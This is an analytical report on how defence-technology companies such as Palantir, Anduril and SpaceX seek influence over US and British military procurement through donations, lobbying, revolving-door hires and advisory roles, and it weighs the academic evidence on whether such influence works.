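Defence-tech investors' total spending on the 2026 midterm elections is hard to calculate because some of them gave to committees with wider aims. One of these committees was Leading the Future, a super PAC that technology figures launched in 2025 to oppose the growing backlash against AI. Those figures included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, according to CNN's *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms*.

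One of its targets was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress on a promise to regulate AI more. Bores used to be an engineer at Palantir, and says he quit in 2019 because of its work for ICE. Leading the Future has money from a Palantir co-founder, but an affiliate used Palantir's unpopularity with Democrats against Bores, in an advertisement that attacked him for having worked there and told voters that his technology powered ICE. By February the industry's committee had spent more than $1 million on advertisements against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026).

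The Bores campaign is evidence that these donors want to influence AI regulation, but it reveals little about military contracts, and not all of Leading the Future's money is defence spending. Donations can also backfire. By April 2026 some Democrats were returning Palantir-linked contributions or giving the money away, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Reject Palantir Donations, Citing Surveillance* (2026).

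### Why it is hard to tell whether money works

Suppose a committee of 20 legislators is voting on whether to buy a drone, and ten of them already support it. The manufacturer donates to eight of those ten, and everyone votes as they had always intended. All eight recipients vote yes, compared with two of the twelve legislators who received nothing. The donations appear to have had a large effect, even though they didn't change any votes.

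The selection problem is that companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, who represent the towns where their factories are, or who are likely to win. *All Politics is Local*, a study of federal contracts, found that when companies lost political power, they moved their donations to more electable politicians. It also found that local politicians gave companies the greatest advantage in winning contracts, and suggested that these politicians wanted to protect jobs and their own re-election. They might have helped a large local employer without the donations. Big, successful companies also give more and win more contracts, whether or not one causes the other. In a 2017 interview with Kellogg Insight, the economist Jörg Spenkuch made the same point about Donald Trump's support for energy companies. The companies had given his campaign nearly $1 million, but he had supported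 the industry from the start, and nobody knew what he would have done without the money.

Researchers try to get round this problem by comparing companies that backed narrow winners with companies that backed narrow losers. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should be similar. If the companies that backed winners do better afterwards, having an ally in office probably helped.

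This still doesn't isolate the effect of the donation. A company may have backed a candidate because he liked its products, and his victory could then help the company even if the donation didn't influence him. A positive result could therefore overstate what the money bought. A result of zero is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that neither the donation nor the candidate's sympathy was worth much to the company.

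### What the studies found

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Spenkuch used the method on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. They measured the benefit by share prices, since investors should pay more for a company that is about to receive favours. They report in a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that shares in companies that had backed narrow winners did no better than shares in companies that had backed narrow losers. They also found no benefit when they compared share prices with changes in the betting odds on Senate races. The result was the same when they looked only at companies with more connections, or only at elections after the Supreme Court loosened the limits on political spending in 2010.

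The study could rule out an average benefit of more than 0.3 per cent of a company's value for each extra winning candidate it had supported. For a company worth $100 billion, that limit is $300 million, far more than a PAC can give a candidate. Donations are therefore unlikely to routinely produce large increases in a company's value, but they could still win it an occasional contract. The study also covers companies of all kinds, most of which do not depend on the government as a customer.

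Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016), in *Political Influence and Government Investment*, also used close elections and found that companies with political influence won more and larger federal contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight, and were better at renegotiating the terms afterwards. The effect on winning a contract was modest. In one version of the work, companies that had backed the winner of a close race were 1.7 per cent more likely to receive one. Both sets of results can be right, because a few extra contracts on easy terms might hardly move a large company's share price. The findings on competition and oversight matter more here, since they suggest that influence affects how carefully officials supervise a contract as well as who gets it. The study covers all federal contracts, though, so its averages may not hold for defence alone.

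In the closest study of defence, the economists Şenay Ağca and Deniz Igan examined which companies benefited when military spending rose unexpectedly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which contractors had no part in causing. In a draft, Ağca and Igan (2015) reported that contracts for politically connected companies almost doubled, while those for other companies grew by less than 10 per cent. They found no similar effect at other agencies. The published version, *The Lion's Share*, in the Journal of Law and Economics, is more cautious. Companies that lobbied received defence contracts about a third larger than companies that did not, but Ağca and Igan state that their data cannot establish a causal link.

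The researchers checked whether the companies that lobbied were simply better suited to the work, and found the opposite. In an article for the economics site ProMarket, they explain that lobbying was associated with larger contracts mainly for companies that were smaller or performing worse, and for those whose awards received less scrutiny. This counts against the idea that the Pentagon was choosing the best suppliers, who also happened to lobby.

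But the same pattern could have an innocent explanation. The Pentagon already knows what Lockheed Martin can do. A small company may need a lobbyist to find out what the Pentagon plans to buy, or to tell officials that it exists, so it would gain more from lobbying even if nobody did it a favour. In their working paper, also called *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan think favours fit the evidence better, but accept that they cannot rule out this explanation.

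A study summarised by The Journalist's Resource found no evidence that politics affected defence contracts more than other federal contracts. Politics may have affected them less, because defence contracts depended more on long working relationships. The study's author thought that donations usually bought access rather than a particular decision, though access could still be valuable.

Results from Brazil show that the method can find a large effect where there is one. *The Spoils of Victory* (2015) compared companies that had backed narrow winners with those that had backed narrow losers for the lower house of Congress. When a public-works company's candidate from the ruling Workers' Party won, the company could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times its donation. In their introduction, Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson suggest that corporate money carries more weight in countries where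 individuals donate less, and note that American researchers have struggled to find any clear return on donations.

On this evidence, political connections probably help some companies win defence contracts in the United States, especially weaker companies and contracts that get little scrutiny. Campaign donations alone seem to have little effect. None of these studies covers AI suppliers, and repeating them for AI would be hard because the usual public database of contracts leaves out OTs.

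The studies are also mostly about who gets the money. Ağca and Igan started from a budget that had already grown, so their result cannot show that lobbying made it grow. Projects that Congress adds to the budget without a Pentagon request would be a better test of that. Taxpayers for Common Sense blames lobbying for such contracts. Anyone can find them by comparing the Pentagon's request with the final law, but the same selection problem applies, because a legislator may add a project to protect local jobs whether or not the company lobbies.

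### From request to directive

Companies also ask for changes to how the Pentagon buys, such as Hegseth's 2025 order making OTs the default for software. The Bulletin traces public requests for wider use of OTs back to 2018, when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, testified to the House Armed Services Committee and praised the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office for using them. In 2019, as chair of the Defense Innovation Board, an official advisory group, he recommended them. Palantir's Shyam Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with OTs. That year an industry group, the Software in Defense Coalition, complained to senators that the department had not used them "to their fullest extent". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in a blog post in 2025.

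Companies and investors asked for the change repeatedly and eventually got it, but Hegseth may have made the same decision without them. The law that let the Pentagon move straight from an OT prototype to production dates from November 2015, before any of these requests. The number of OT awards more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024, so Hegseth may have been speeding up something officials were already doing. As early as September 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that the Pentagon's rules were so burdensome that many businesses refused to work with it.

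To show influence, researchers would need internal drafts or messages in which officials changed the policy after hearing from a company. A list of all the companies' requests, including those the government refused, would also help. If officials granted most of them, even ones they had previously opposed, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than a single granted request.

Most of this campaign would not appear in the lobbying figures, because federal law does not count public testimony to Congress, work on an official advisory committee or a published article as a lobbying contact. Schmidt, for example, also chaired a government commission on AI that pressed for more military spending on the technology. Critics objected that his venture firm was investing in AI start-ups at the same time.

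### Palantir's Democratic hires

Many Democrats disliked Palantir's work for ICE, and in 2026 the company began to hire people with ties to the party. It first took on Cristina Antelo and Debra Dixon of the lobbying firm Ferox Strategies. Antelo had worked for a committee of Senate Democrats and Dixon for a Democratic congressman. *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree* (Shaw, 2026) reports that in June the company added Begich and the former chief of staff to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House. Legis1 reports that Palantir registered another lobbying firm, Avōq, the same month.

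Antelo told NOTUS that people in Washington had been reading "a kind of half story" about Palantir. She said she wanted to give accurate information to members of Congress, including those responsible for oversight, and to start with Democrats.

In November, days after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, the former Montana senator Jon Tester, also a Democrat, confirmed that he was advising Palantir. Tester said he had spoken to many people at the company to make sure he shared its values, and found most of them "very much about people's privacy" (Lloyd, 2026, *Former U.S. Sen. Jon Tester takes advisory role with Palantir*). He saw an opportunity to "set the record straight". He would not reveal his pay.

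EconoTimes reports that Tester describes the job as "not lobbying" and expects to work on government services. Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office, so he is barred until January 2027. If his description is accurate, he does not have to register as a lobbyist and Palantir does not have to name him in its lobbying reports, so outsiders can learn what he does only from him and the company.

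Contractors may make these hires more to keep contracts or limit scrutiny than to win new work. In April 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and two members of the House asked ICE and the Department of Homeland Security to account for their Palantir tools and the personal data they use. Wyden's office plans to ask again when the Democrats take control in January, and may try to compel Palantir to answer. Palantir has denied building a government-wide database on Americans, and says its customers control the information they put into its software.

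Correcting a false impression is a legitimate reason to lobby. If Palantir is right that its critics are mistaken, better-informed legislators should still be willing to ask ICE for documents and hold hearings. It would be more worrying if legislators who had met the new lobbyists dropped their questions without getting answers.

### Global Counsel and the British contract

Peter Mandelson, a former Labour minister, co-founded the lobbying and advisory firm Global Counsel in 2010. Palantir was a client. Byline Times' *‘My Personal Pride and Joy’* (2026) reports that Mandelson kept a large financial stake in the firm when he became Britain's ambassador to Washington in February 2025, although officials had advised that his interest would have to end.

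Seventeen days after Mandelson took up the post, he and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, visited Palantir's Washington office and met Karp. *Peter Mandelson's Fixing of Keir Starmer’s Visit to Spytech Firm Palantir* (Overton and Colbert, 2025) reported that Global Counsel represented the company. The Cabinet Office told the Good Law Project, a campaign group, that the embassy had organised the visit, that it was informal and that nobody took minutes. According to the government's account in Parallel Parliament's *Prime Minister* (2026), Starmer heard a short presentation, toured the building and met some staff.

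In September, as Trump arrived in Britain on a state visit, Palantir announced that it would invest £1.5 billion in the country and expand its work for the Ministry of Defence to £750 million over five years. In December, the ministry signed a £240 million contract with Palantir, about three times the value of the one it replaced, without inviting other companies to bid.

In answers published in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Mandelson had "no influence" on the award to Palantir and that the defence secretary had made the decision alone. He said the government had not held a competition because the contract covered existing services, there was a technical case for staying with Palantir, and the previous, Conservative government had signed the original agreement in 2022. The MP Martin Wrigley replied that the ministry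 had cited the "significant cost" of switching in its own notice, and that Palantir was now charging a locked-in customer more.

Officials have since released some of Mandelson's correspondence. In July 2025 he asked Starmer's aides whether the prime minister would like to meet Thiel. In August, while officials were preparing the Palantir announcement, he wrote, "I am reluctant to intervene on Palantir." This suggests that he was keeping his distance by then, though it may also mean that somebody had asked him to step in. Byline Times reports that the government blacked out much of the surrounding material, including an entire letter from Mandelson to Starmer about the technology deal. The ministry has no record of formal correspondence with Global Counsel while Mandelson was ambassador, according to UK Parliament's *Global Counsel* (2026), but that answer does not cover informal contacts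 or other departments.

The released papers suggest privileged access. A client of the ambassador's firm got a visit from the prime minister within weeks, which a British competitor would have struggled to arrange. The papers do not show that this access produced the contract. Palantir had also won its 2022 agreement without competition, and vendor lock-in could explain why the ministry renewed it. Lock-in is a less convincing explanation for the tripled value, unless Palantir raised its prices or the ministry wanted much more software. The government could partly settle the question by publishing how it arrived at £240 million.

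Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025 over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Global Counsel's clients left for the same reason, and the firm went into administration in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mandelson Firm Global Counsel to Close Amid Epstein Scandal* (2026).

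## What happens when people move between contractors and government?

Christian Brose ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and is now chief strategy officer at Anduril. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army. The two moves could affect procurement differently. Brose brings Anduril knowledge of how Congress handles the defence budget, while Obadal knows the products of a company the Army buys from.

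### Four mechanisms

An official may favour a company that might later hire him. Hartung (2023), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the example of General James Cartwright, who stopped the Army from cancelling Raytheon's surveillance balloon, JLENS, in 2010 and joined Raytheon's board after he retired. The board seat looks like a reward, though Cartwright may simply have believed in the balloon, and Raytheon may choose directors who believe in its products. Researchers could check whether an official's support for a company grew once he had the prospect of a job there. They could also compare officials who later joined the company with colleagues in similar posts who didn't.

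Officials who help a contractor could also be rewarded with a better job in government. A letter from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cites reports that Elon Musk recommended Troy Meink for secretary of the Air Force. Meink had earlier been a senior official at the agency that runs American spy satellites, where he reportedly helped Musk's company SpaceX win $2.5 billion in contracts. According to the letter, an inspector general reviewed his conduct, though a review does not establish wrongdoing. Musk could also have recommended Meink because he admired his work, without any deal between them.

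Former officials can also sell access to their old colleagues. Lloyd Austin, Joe Biden's defence secretary, became an adviser to companies after leaving office. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, reports that Warren and a Republican senator, Rick Scott, wrote to him with "serious questions" about whether his decisions in office had benefited companies that may now be his clients. Warren pointed out that Austin was working as an adviser and not as a registered lobbyist, which seemed to let him avoid the ban on lobbying his former department. One way to test whether former officials are selling access is to see if they become less valuable to clients when their old colleagues leave. Knowledge of the budget process is still useful after a particular senator retires, but a friendship with that senator is worth much less.

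A former executive may bring a company's assumptions into office without meaning to favour the company. Someone who has sold software for ten years may see most military problems as software problems. In that case, the old employer may gain no more than its rivals. If an office started buying more software after the appointment while similar offices under other leaders did not, that would be evidence of this effect. The new leader could still be right to buy more, so researchers would also need to know how well the software worked.

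Finally, an adviser may have a financial stake in a company while helping to decide what the military needs. Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House Armed Services Committee, sits on a commission that advises Congress on the future of the Navy. He is also a registered lobbyist for Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats, according to Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*. The commission plans to look at "expanded use of unmanned systems". Its drafts and minutes could show whether he asked for features that only his client offers. A general recommendation to buy more uncrewed boats would be much weaker evidence of a conflict of interest affecting his advice, since people with no stake also recommend buying them.

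### How many people move?

GAO found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2019. Many of them may do work unrelated to their old offices. An earlier GAO report covered 52 contractors, which employed 2,435 former officials in 2006. GAO estimated from a sample that at least 422 of these officials could have worked on contracts connected with their former agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen.

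POGO's *The Pentagon’s Revolving Door Keeps Spinning* (2022) identified 36 people who left the Pentagon for defence companies in 2021. Public information about job changes is limited, so 36 is a minimum. It also covers only one year's departures, whereas GAO counted everyone already on the payroll. POGO adds that the companies received more than $89 billion in contract obligations that year. But large contractors hire more people and win more contracts anyway, so the figure does not show how much the 36 hires helped them.

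Which offices people leave may matter more. *Slowing the Pentagon's Revolving Door* (2026) argues that the moves are concentrated among officials who set policy rather than those who run individual contracts. It calls the Pentagon's central acquisition office the "hottest exit ramp" into industry. If so, GAO's figure of nine people on the same contracts understates the problem, because a former policy official can help a company without working on a contract they once managed.

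People also move from Congress into the defence industry. Mecklin (2026), in *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition*, mapped the links between the two armed services committees and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. The data, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in August, list 31 people who made this move over ten years, including 21 former committee members and ten senior staff. One is Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who now runs Palantir's defence business.

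Mecklin told Responsible Statecraft that this was "the most direct explanation we've ever seen" of why the defence budget always goes up, but the data cannot support such a strong claim. The budget fell for much of the 1990s. The list also leaves out people who left the committees and did something else, so it doesn't show whether 21 legislators in a decade is a large share. A better test would compare the votes of future industry employees in their last years in Congress with those of their colleagues.

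Some legislators also have a financial stake in contractors without changing jobs. Seven members of the two committees broke the law on disclosing share trades in 2026, usually by reporting late. In December 2025 Representative Lisa McClain, who sits on the House committee, disclosed that her husband had bought $100,000 to $250,000 of shares in Musk's AI company, xAI. xAI merged with SpaceX two months later.

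### Palantir and the Pentagon's AI office

The Tech Transparency Project identified six people who had moved between Palantir and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees AI adoption across the Pentagon. Three went to Palantir from the office or from jobs close to it. They include Greg Little, one of the first officials to run the office, and David Spirk, who helped create it. The other three had worked at Palantir first.

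The six cases are not equally important. One person was a Palantir engineer early in his career, and another said he had been a contractor at the office, not an employee. The investigators looked only for ties to Palantir. They do not say how many people worked at the office or how many went to other suppliers, so their list cannot show that Palantir is unusual.

Joseph Larson, one of the six, worked on AI policy at Palantir for four years, then joined the Pentagon in 2016 and served as deputy chief of Project Maven. While he was there, Anduril reportedly won work on Maven after Google dropped out. Two months after he left in 2019, news came out that Palantir also had a Maven contract. Larson later joined Anduril, returned to the Pentagon to run Maven, and went back to Anduril in March 2024 as a senior vice-president.

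One company that won work on Maven had already employed Larson, and another would do so later. Google's withdrawal left a gap that somebody had to fill, and a person with his experience was an obvious choice to help run the project, but critics understandably find these ties suspicious. The contract files could show who judged the proposals and whether Larson stepped aside. He did not immediately respond to the investigators' questions.

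### Recent appointments

The Wall Street Journal counted more than 36 staff and associates of Musk, Peter Thiel, Palmer Luckey and the investor Marc Andreessen who took government posts in one year, according to Molla's summary in *36 people*. The Journal found them in departments that regulate the four men's companies or give them business.

Anduril, Obadal's former employer, now has a large purchasing agreement with the Army, which he helps to run. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists names him among the officials with industry ties, but does not report whether he had sold any stake in Anduril or recused himself from decisions about it, and includes no response from the Pentagon. If he had no remaining stake and took no part in the agreement, the remaining concern would be that he thinks like an Anduril executive, which may be partly why the administration wanted him.

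Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, co-founded and ran a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. His order to make Maven a program of record was very valuable to Palantir. The Bulletin does not report that his old firm had a stake in Palantir, so the order is not evidence that he acted for personal gain. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary for critical technologies, is also a venture capital adviser. He told companies that if they moved quickly from "concept to combat", "the Department's checkbook is open". He may have absorbed the outlook of venture investors without favouring any particular company.

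In 2025 the Army also swore in four tech executives as officers to help it adopt new technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Palantir and OpenAI sell to the military. Meta had announced a month earlier that it would pursue military contracts jointly with Anduril, according to *What Big Tech's Band of Execs Will Do in the Army*. According to the article, the four have no say in which contracts the Army signs.

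That restriction, if the Army enforces it, prevents the crudest kind of favour, but it doesn't stop an officer from persuading the Army that it needs more of what his company makes. Forbidding this would be hard, because the Army commissioned these officers to advise it on technology.

The Defense Policy Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, raises a similar problem. The 15 people who joined it in summer 2026 include Andreessen, whose firm has a fund for defence and related companies; Blake Masters, another defence-tech investor; and Theo Wold of Palantir. The Bulletin describes the board as a way for the Pentagon to seek investors' views, and reports no divestments or recusals. These three could not outvote the other twelve, although some of the twelve may have interests too. The board's advice would be better evidence of influence than its membership, especially if the Pentagon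 changed a policy after receiving that advice.

### Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the military will need. Musk, Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, lead it under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centres for the government, manages the study and will write the final report, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). Hegseth wants the findings by 28 January 2027. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) reports that Hegseth described the country's innovators and technologists as an advantage that its adversaries lack.

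The Pentagon relies on Musk's SpaceX to launch its satellites, and Luckey's Anduril sells it jammers, interceptors and drones that fly alongside fighter jets. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) points out that both companies could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons.

Forster (2026) reports in *Pentagon Pete's New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* that critics of the project put SpaceX's defence contracts at about $8 billion and Anduril's at about $25 billion. The Anduril figure probably includes the $20 billion ceiling on its Army agreement, most of which the Army has not committed to spend. This uncommitted portion makes the conflict of interest worse, because a study calling for many more drones could lead the Army to order far more under the existing agreement.

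Meridian had met at least twice by 2 November, when three watchdog groups, including POGO, sued the Pentagon. They argue that Meridian is legally a federal advisory committee, so it needs a charter, open meetings and a fair balance of members. POGO's *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee* (2026) says that more than a dozen other members have substantial financial interests in the outcome.

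The Pentagon answered the ethical complaint before the lawsuit. A spokesperson told NPR that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations, and that it applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. This defence is reasonable if MITRE's analysts can overrule Musk and Luckey, but much weaker if the two men choose the questions and MITRE writes up their answers.

The Pentagon would not say whether Musk and Luckey are special government employees, according to The Dispute Index, and neither man's company answered NPR's questions about conflicts of interest. Michigan Public (2025) explains that people with this temporary status do not have to sell their businesses, but must follow conflict-of-interest laws and recuse themselves when necessary. Musk had that status in 2025, when he led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort. He and the White House said then that they would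 avoid conflicts.

A report from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren found that Musk's companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal enforcement actions before Trump took office, and that many of those actions had since stalled or ended. The report acknowledges that not every conflict of interest it lists for Musk was a violation. The administration might also have dropped some cases because it wanted less regulation in general. Researchers could test whether Musk's government role mattered by comparing the outcomes with those of similar cases against companies whose owners had no such role.

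Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, another of the groups suing, predicts that Meridian will recommend "much more spending, on more AI-enabled weaponry". He may well be right, but Hegseth already wants an "AI-first" force, and people with nothing to gain might have given him the same advice. It would be more incriminating if the study recommended features that only SpaceX or Anduril could supply, against the advice of MITRE's own analysts. Outsiders may find this hard to check, because the Pentagon plans to classify one version of the findings.

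### Reflection AI

Reflection AI, a fairly new company, was among those that agreed in spring 2026 to supply AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. One of its investors is 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. He was the lead partner on the investment, according to the Bulletin, which calls the case a red flag for self-dealing. The president's son could gain from a decision by officials who answer to the president, though this isn't strictly the revolving door because nobody changed jobs.

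Trump Jr. has no government post, so he has no official decisions to recuse himself from. His firm could sell its stake in Reflection AI, or the Pentagon could show that officials chose the company on the same terms as the others. The Bulletin does not report either, and it quotes no official response. The Pentagon signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and others, but Reflection AI is a newcomer, so its selection needs more explanation than Google's. The Pentagon has published little about the agreements and could start by releasing its selection criteria.

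### Do the moves change decisions?

Case studies can't show how often a move changes what the government buys. Statistical studies can get closer, though some of the best come from outside defence. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office, who make many similar decisions and often leave for private firms. They found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. This leniency led to weaker patents, judging by how often later patents cited them.

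This is good evidence that some officials favour firms that might later hire them. A similar study of the Pentagon would be hard to do, because an official there may make only a few large decisions that have little in common.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen tested whether former officials sell access. They found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by 24 per cent when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about Congress as before, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection. But most of the revenue remained, and some of that was presumably for expertise. The study covers lobbying in general, not just for defence companies.

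Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser measured how share prices moved when the government announced Senate-confirmed appointees to the Defense Department under six administrations. Share prices rose at companies with ties to an appointee, especially when the job was senior or the news was unexpected. They also rose when companies hired former officials.

Close rivals of the appointee's old company did not gain, though they should have if investors had only expected the appointee to spend more on defence or to prefer a certain type of product. Investors therefore seem to have expected a benefit for the old company in particular. That need not mean corruption, because an official who knows a company's products well may buy the good ones sooner. The research on campaign donations, by contrast, found no such gain.

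Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So studied what happened after the 1994 elections, when the Republicans took control of Congress. They found that companies with Republican-connected directors won more federal contracts, while companies with Democratic-connected directors won fewer. The companies that gained are unlikely to have become better suppliers in the same year. The result covers all federal contracts, not just defence.

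These studies make a fairly strong case that connections are valuable to companies, but they provide much less evidence about whether the military gets worse equipment or pays more for it as a result. POGO's *Brass Parachutes* argues that the revolving door weakens competition and raises prices. That is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to compare prices for similar products from connected and unconnected companies. OTs make this comparison harder because they leave officials with less information about costs.

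### The need for expertise

The government will buy technology badly if none of its officials understand it. Many people who do understand it work for companies that sell it, and they may not want to spend their whole careers in government. A strict ban on returning to industry would keep out some good engineers. It could also protect the big prime contractors, which already employ many people who know the system. Mecklin, though a critic, told Responsible Statecraft that a company trying to enter the defence market benefits greatly from hiring people who understand how Congress funds defence.

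This is a good argument for letting people change jobs, but it does not justify every practice that accompanies the move. An engineer can bring expertise to the Pentagon without keeping shares in a supplier, and a company can learn how budgets work without paying a former official to lobby former colleagues.

Founders are a harder case, because Musk and Luckey could not sell their stakes without giving up much of what they have built. If the Pentagon wants their advice, it has to accept their conflict of interest, but it does not have to put them in charge. MITRE could have led the study with independent engineers and interviewed both men, along with their competitors.

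## Do contractors change what the public and officials believe about threats?

Donations and well-placed friends can help one company win a contract over another. A company that persuades a country it is in danger could achieve more, because alarmed legislators may increase the whole military budget. Contractors make that case by publishing manifestos, paying for research at think tanks, sitting on official commissions, advertising and giving interviews. They sometimes also fight coverage they dislike, as Palantir did when it sued a Swiss magazine. It is harder to check whether their claims change anyone's mind than whether the claims are true.

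### Shyam Sankar's argument

Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published the essay *The Defense Reformation* in October 2024. Three months later, he gave senators the whole essay along with a short statement in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025). He argues that China is a serious threat, that the United States has lost its ability to deter enemies because of the Pentagon's bureaucracy, and that the Pentagon should buy faster and from more commercial companies.

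Sankar calls China a "peer adversary" that has replaced America as the world's best mass producer. He told senators that Xi Jinping had ordered China's forces to be ready to invade Taiwan before the end of the decade, and that Chinese shipyards were building transport vessels that could be used in an invasion. Such an order doesn't mean that Xi has decided to invade. The Pentagon shares the companies' concern and calls China its "pacing threat", though it has its own interest in a bigger budget. Hartung and Semler, who criticise the industry, object mainly to the American strategy of being able to intervene anywhere at short notice. One can share that objection and still think China's build-up is real.

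Sankar argues that "the West has empirically lost deterrence", citing Russia's war in Ukraine, the killing of 1,200 people in Israel, more than 300 Iranian attacks on American bases and China's military activity around Taiwan. The list shows that the world has become more violent, but not how many other attacks deterrence prevented. Deterrence has so far held in Taiwan, the most important case for his argument. The attacks on American bases support his claim better, although faster procurement might not have stopped them.

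Sankar also says that the country has only enough ammunition for days of a major war. Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) write in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, an article for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, that some key munitions would run out in a week. In a Wall Street Journal interview with Sankar, Jenkins wrote that antiship missiles would run out on day eight of a war over Taiwan. Sankar works for a contractor, Andreessen Horowitz invests in defence companies, and Jenkins was interviewing Sankar, so the three sources are less independent than they may appear.

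The complaint about bureaucracy has the best independent support. Rumsfeld was making it in 2001, before Palantir existed. Toh and Ayoub, who want stricter rules for military AI, agree with Sankar that mergers among contractors slowed innovation. Sankar's most striking statistic is that specialist defence companies received 6 per cent of defence spending before the fall of the Berlin Wall and receive 86 per cent now. However, according to the note to his chart, the figures cover mainly major weapon systems, so they leave out part of what the Pentagon buys.

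The military's outdated technology has another possible explanation. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that for years the money went to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the equipment they required. If she is right, then with faster procurement the military might have bought more armoured vehicles for those wars and still neglected what it needed against China.

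Sankar's proposed solution has less support than his account of the problem. His best example is SpaceX, which he says developed a rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion. But SpaceX has also had to compete for private customers' satellite launches, while a company selling targeting software has few customers except governments. Speed doesn't guarantee quality either. Toh and Ayoub report that drones from American start-ups made frequent errors in Ukraine, were hard to repair and failed under fairly basic jamming.

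Several of the theses would help Palantir. For example, Sankar wants the Pentagon to obey the law requiring it to consider commercial products first, which Palantir used to sue the Army in 2016. He also argues that government attempts to prevent vendor lock-in at the start of a project will fail. But he wants several companies to compete and their products to work together from the beginning, which would make Palantir easier to replace.

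Some commentators outside the company have praised the essay. The Australian analyst Shoebridge (2024), in *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover*, admits that Sankar "has a dog in the fight" but calls his diagnosis compelling. The defence blogger CDR Salamander, in *Nailing your Theses to the Pentagon Metro's Door*, is also enthusiastic but rejects the essay's claim that stockpiles are irrelevant and only the production rate matters.

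### Alex Karp's book

Karp wrote *The Technological Republic* (2025) with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. Sankar's essay is about how the Pentagon buys, while the book is a moral argument for working on weapons at all. Karp and Zamiska say that Silicon Valley's engineers owe the country a "moral debt" because the government helped to create Silicon Valley, but that the engineers have spent decades building apps instead of repaying it. They also say that the atomic age is ending and that the next era of deterrence will be based on AI. They argue that American companies must build AI weapons because America's adversaries will build them whatever Americans decide.

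The history is largely right. Toh and Ayoub trace the technology behind Google's search engine and Apple's Siri to Pentagon-funded research. But engineers could repay a debt to their country in other ways, such as paying taxes or working on medicine. Karp and Zamiska also treat their prediction about adversaries as settled when they write that these countries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". If a rival government would accept limits that both sides could verify, the case for building the weapons would be weaker.

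In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points and posted them on X. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the post had 32 million views within days. Palantir also called for the country to consider bringing back conscription, and described Germany's disarmament after the Second World War as an overcorrection. The line about cultures drew the most criticism, and DW's *Palantir* (2026) reported that critics saw the post as evidence of "techno-fascism", so many of the views may have come from people who disliked what they read.

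Palantir may not have been trying to change what people thought about China. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Karpf (2026), who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, calls the book little more than a recruitment brochure. He reads the manifesto as a way of showing the Trump administration that Palantir is on its side. He also points out that the company's shares were trading at more than 230 times its earnings, and that Trump had recently praised Palantir online and included its stock ticker. If Karpf is right, the manifesto could help Palantir with officials or investors even without persuading anyone that the country was in danger.

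### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created this commission in 2018 to advance American leadership in AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired it. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio. Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft now share the Pentagon's big cloud contract with Google.

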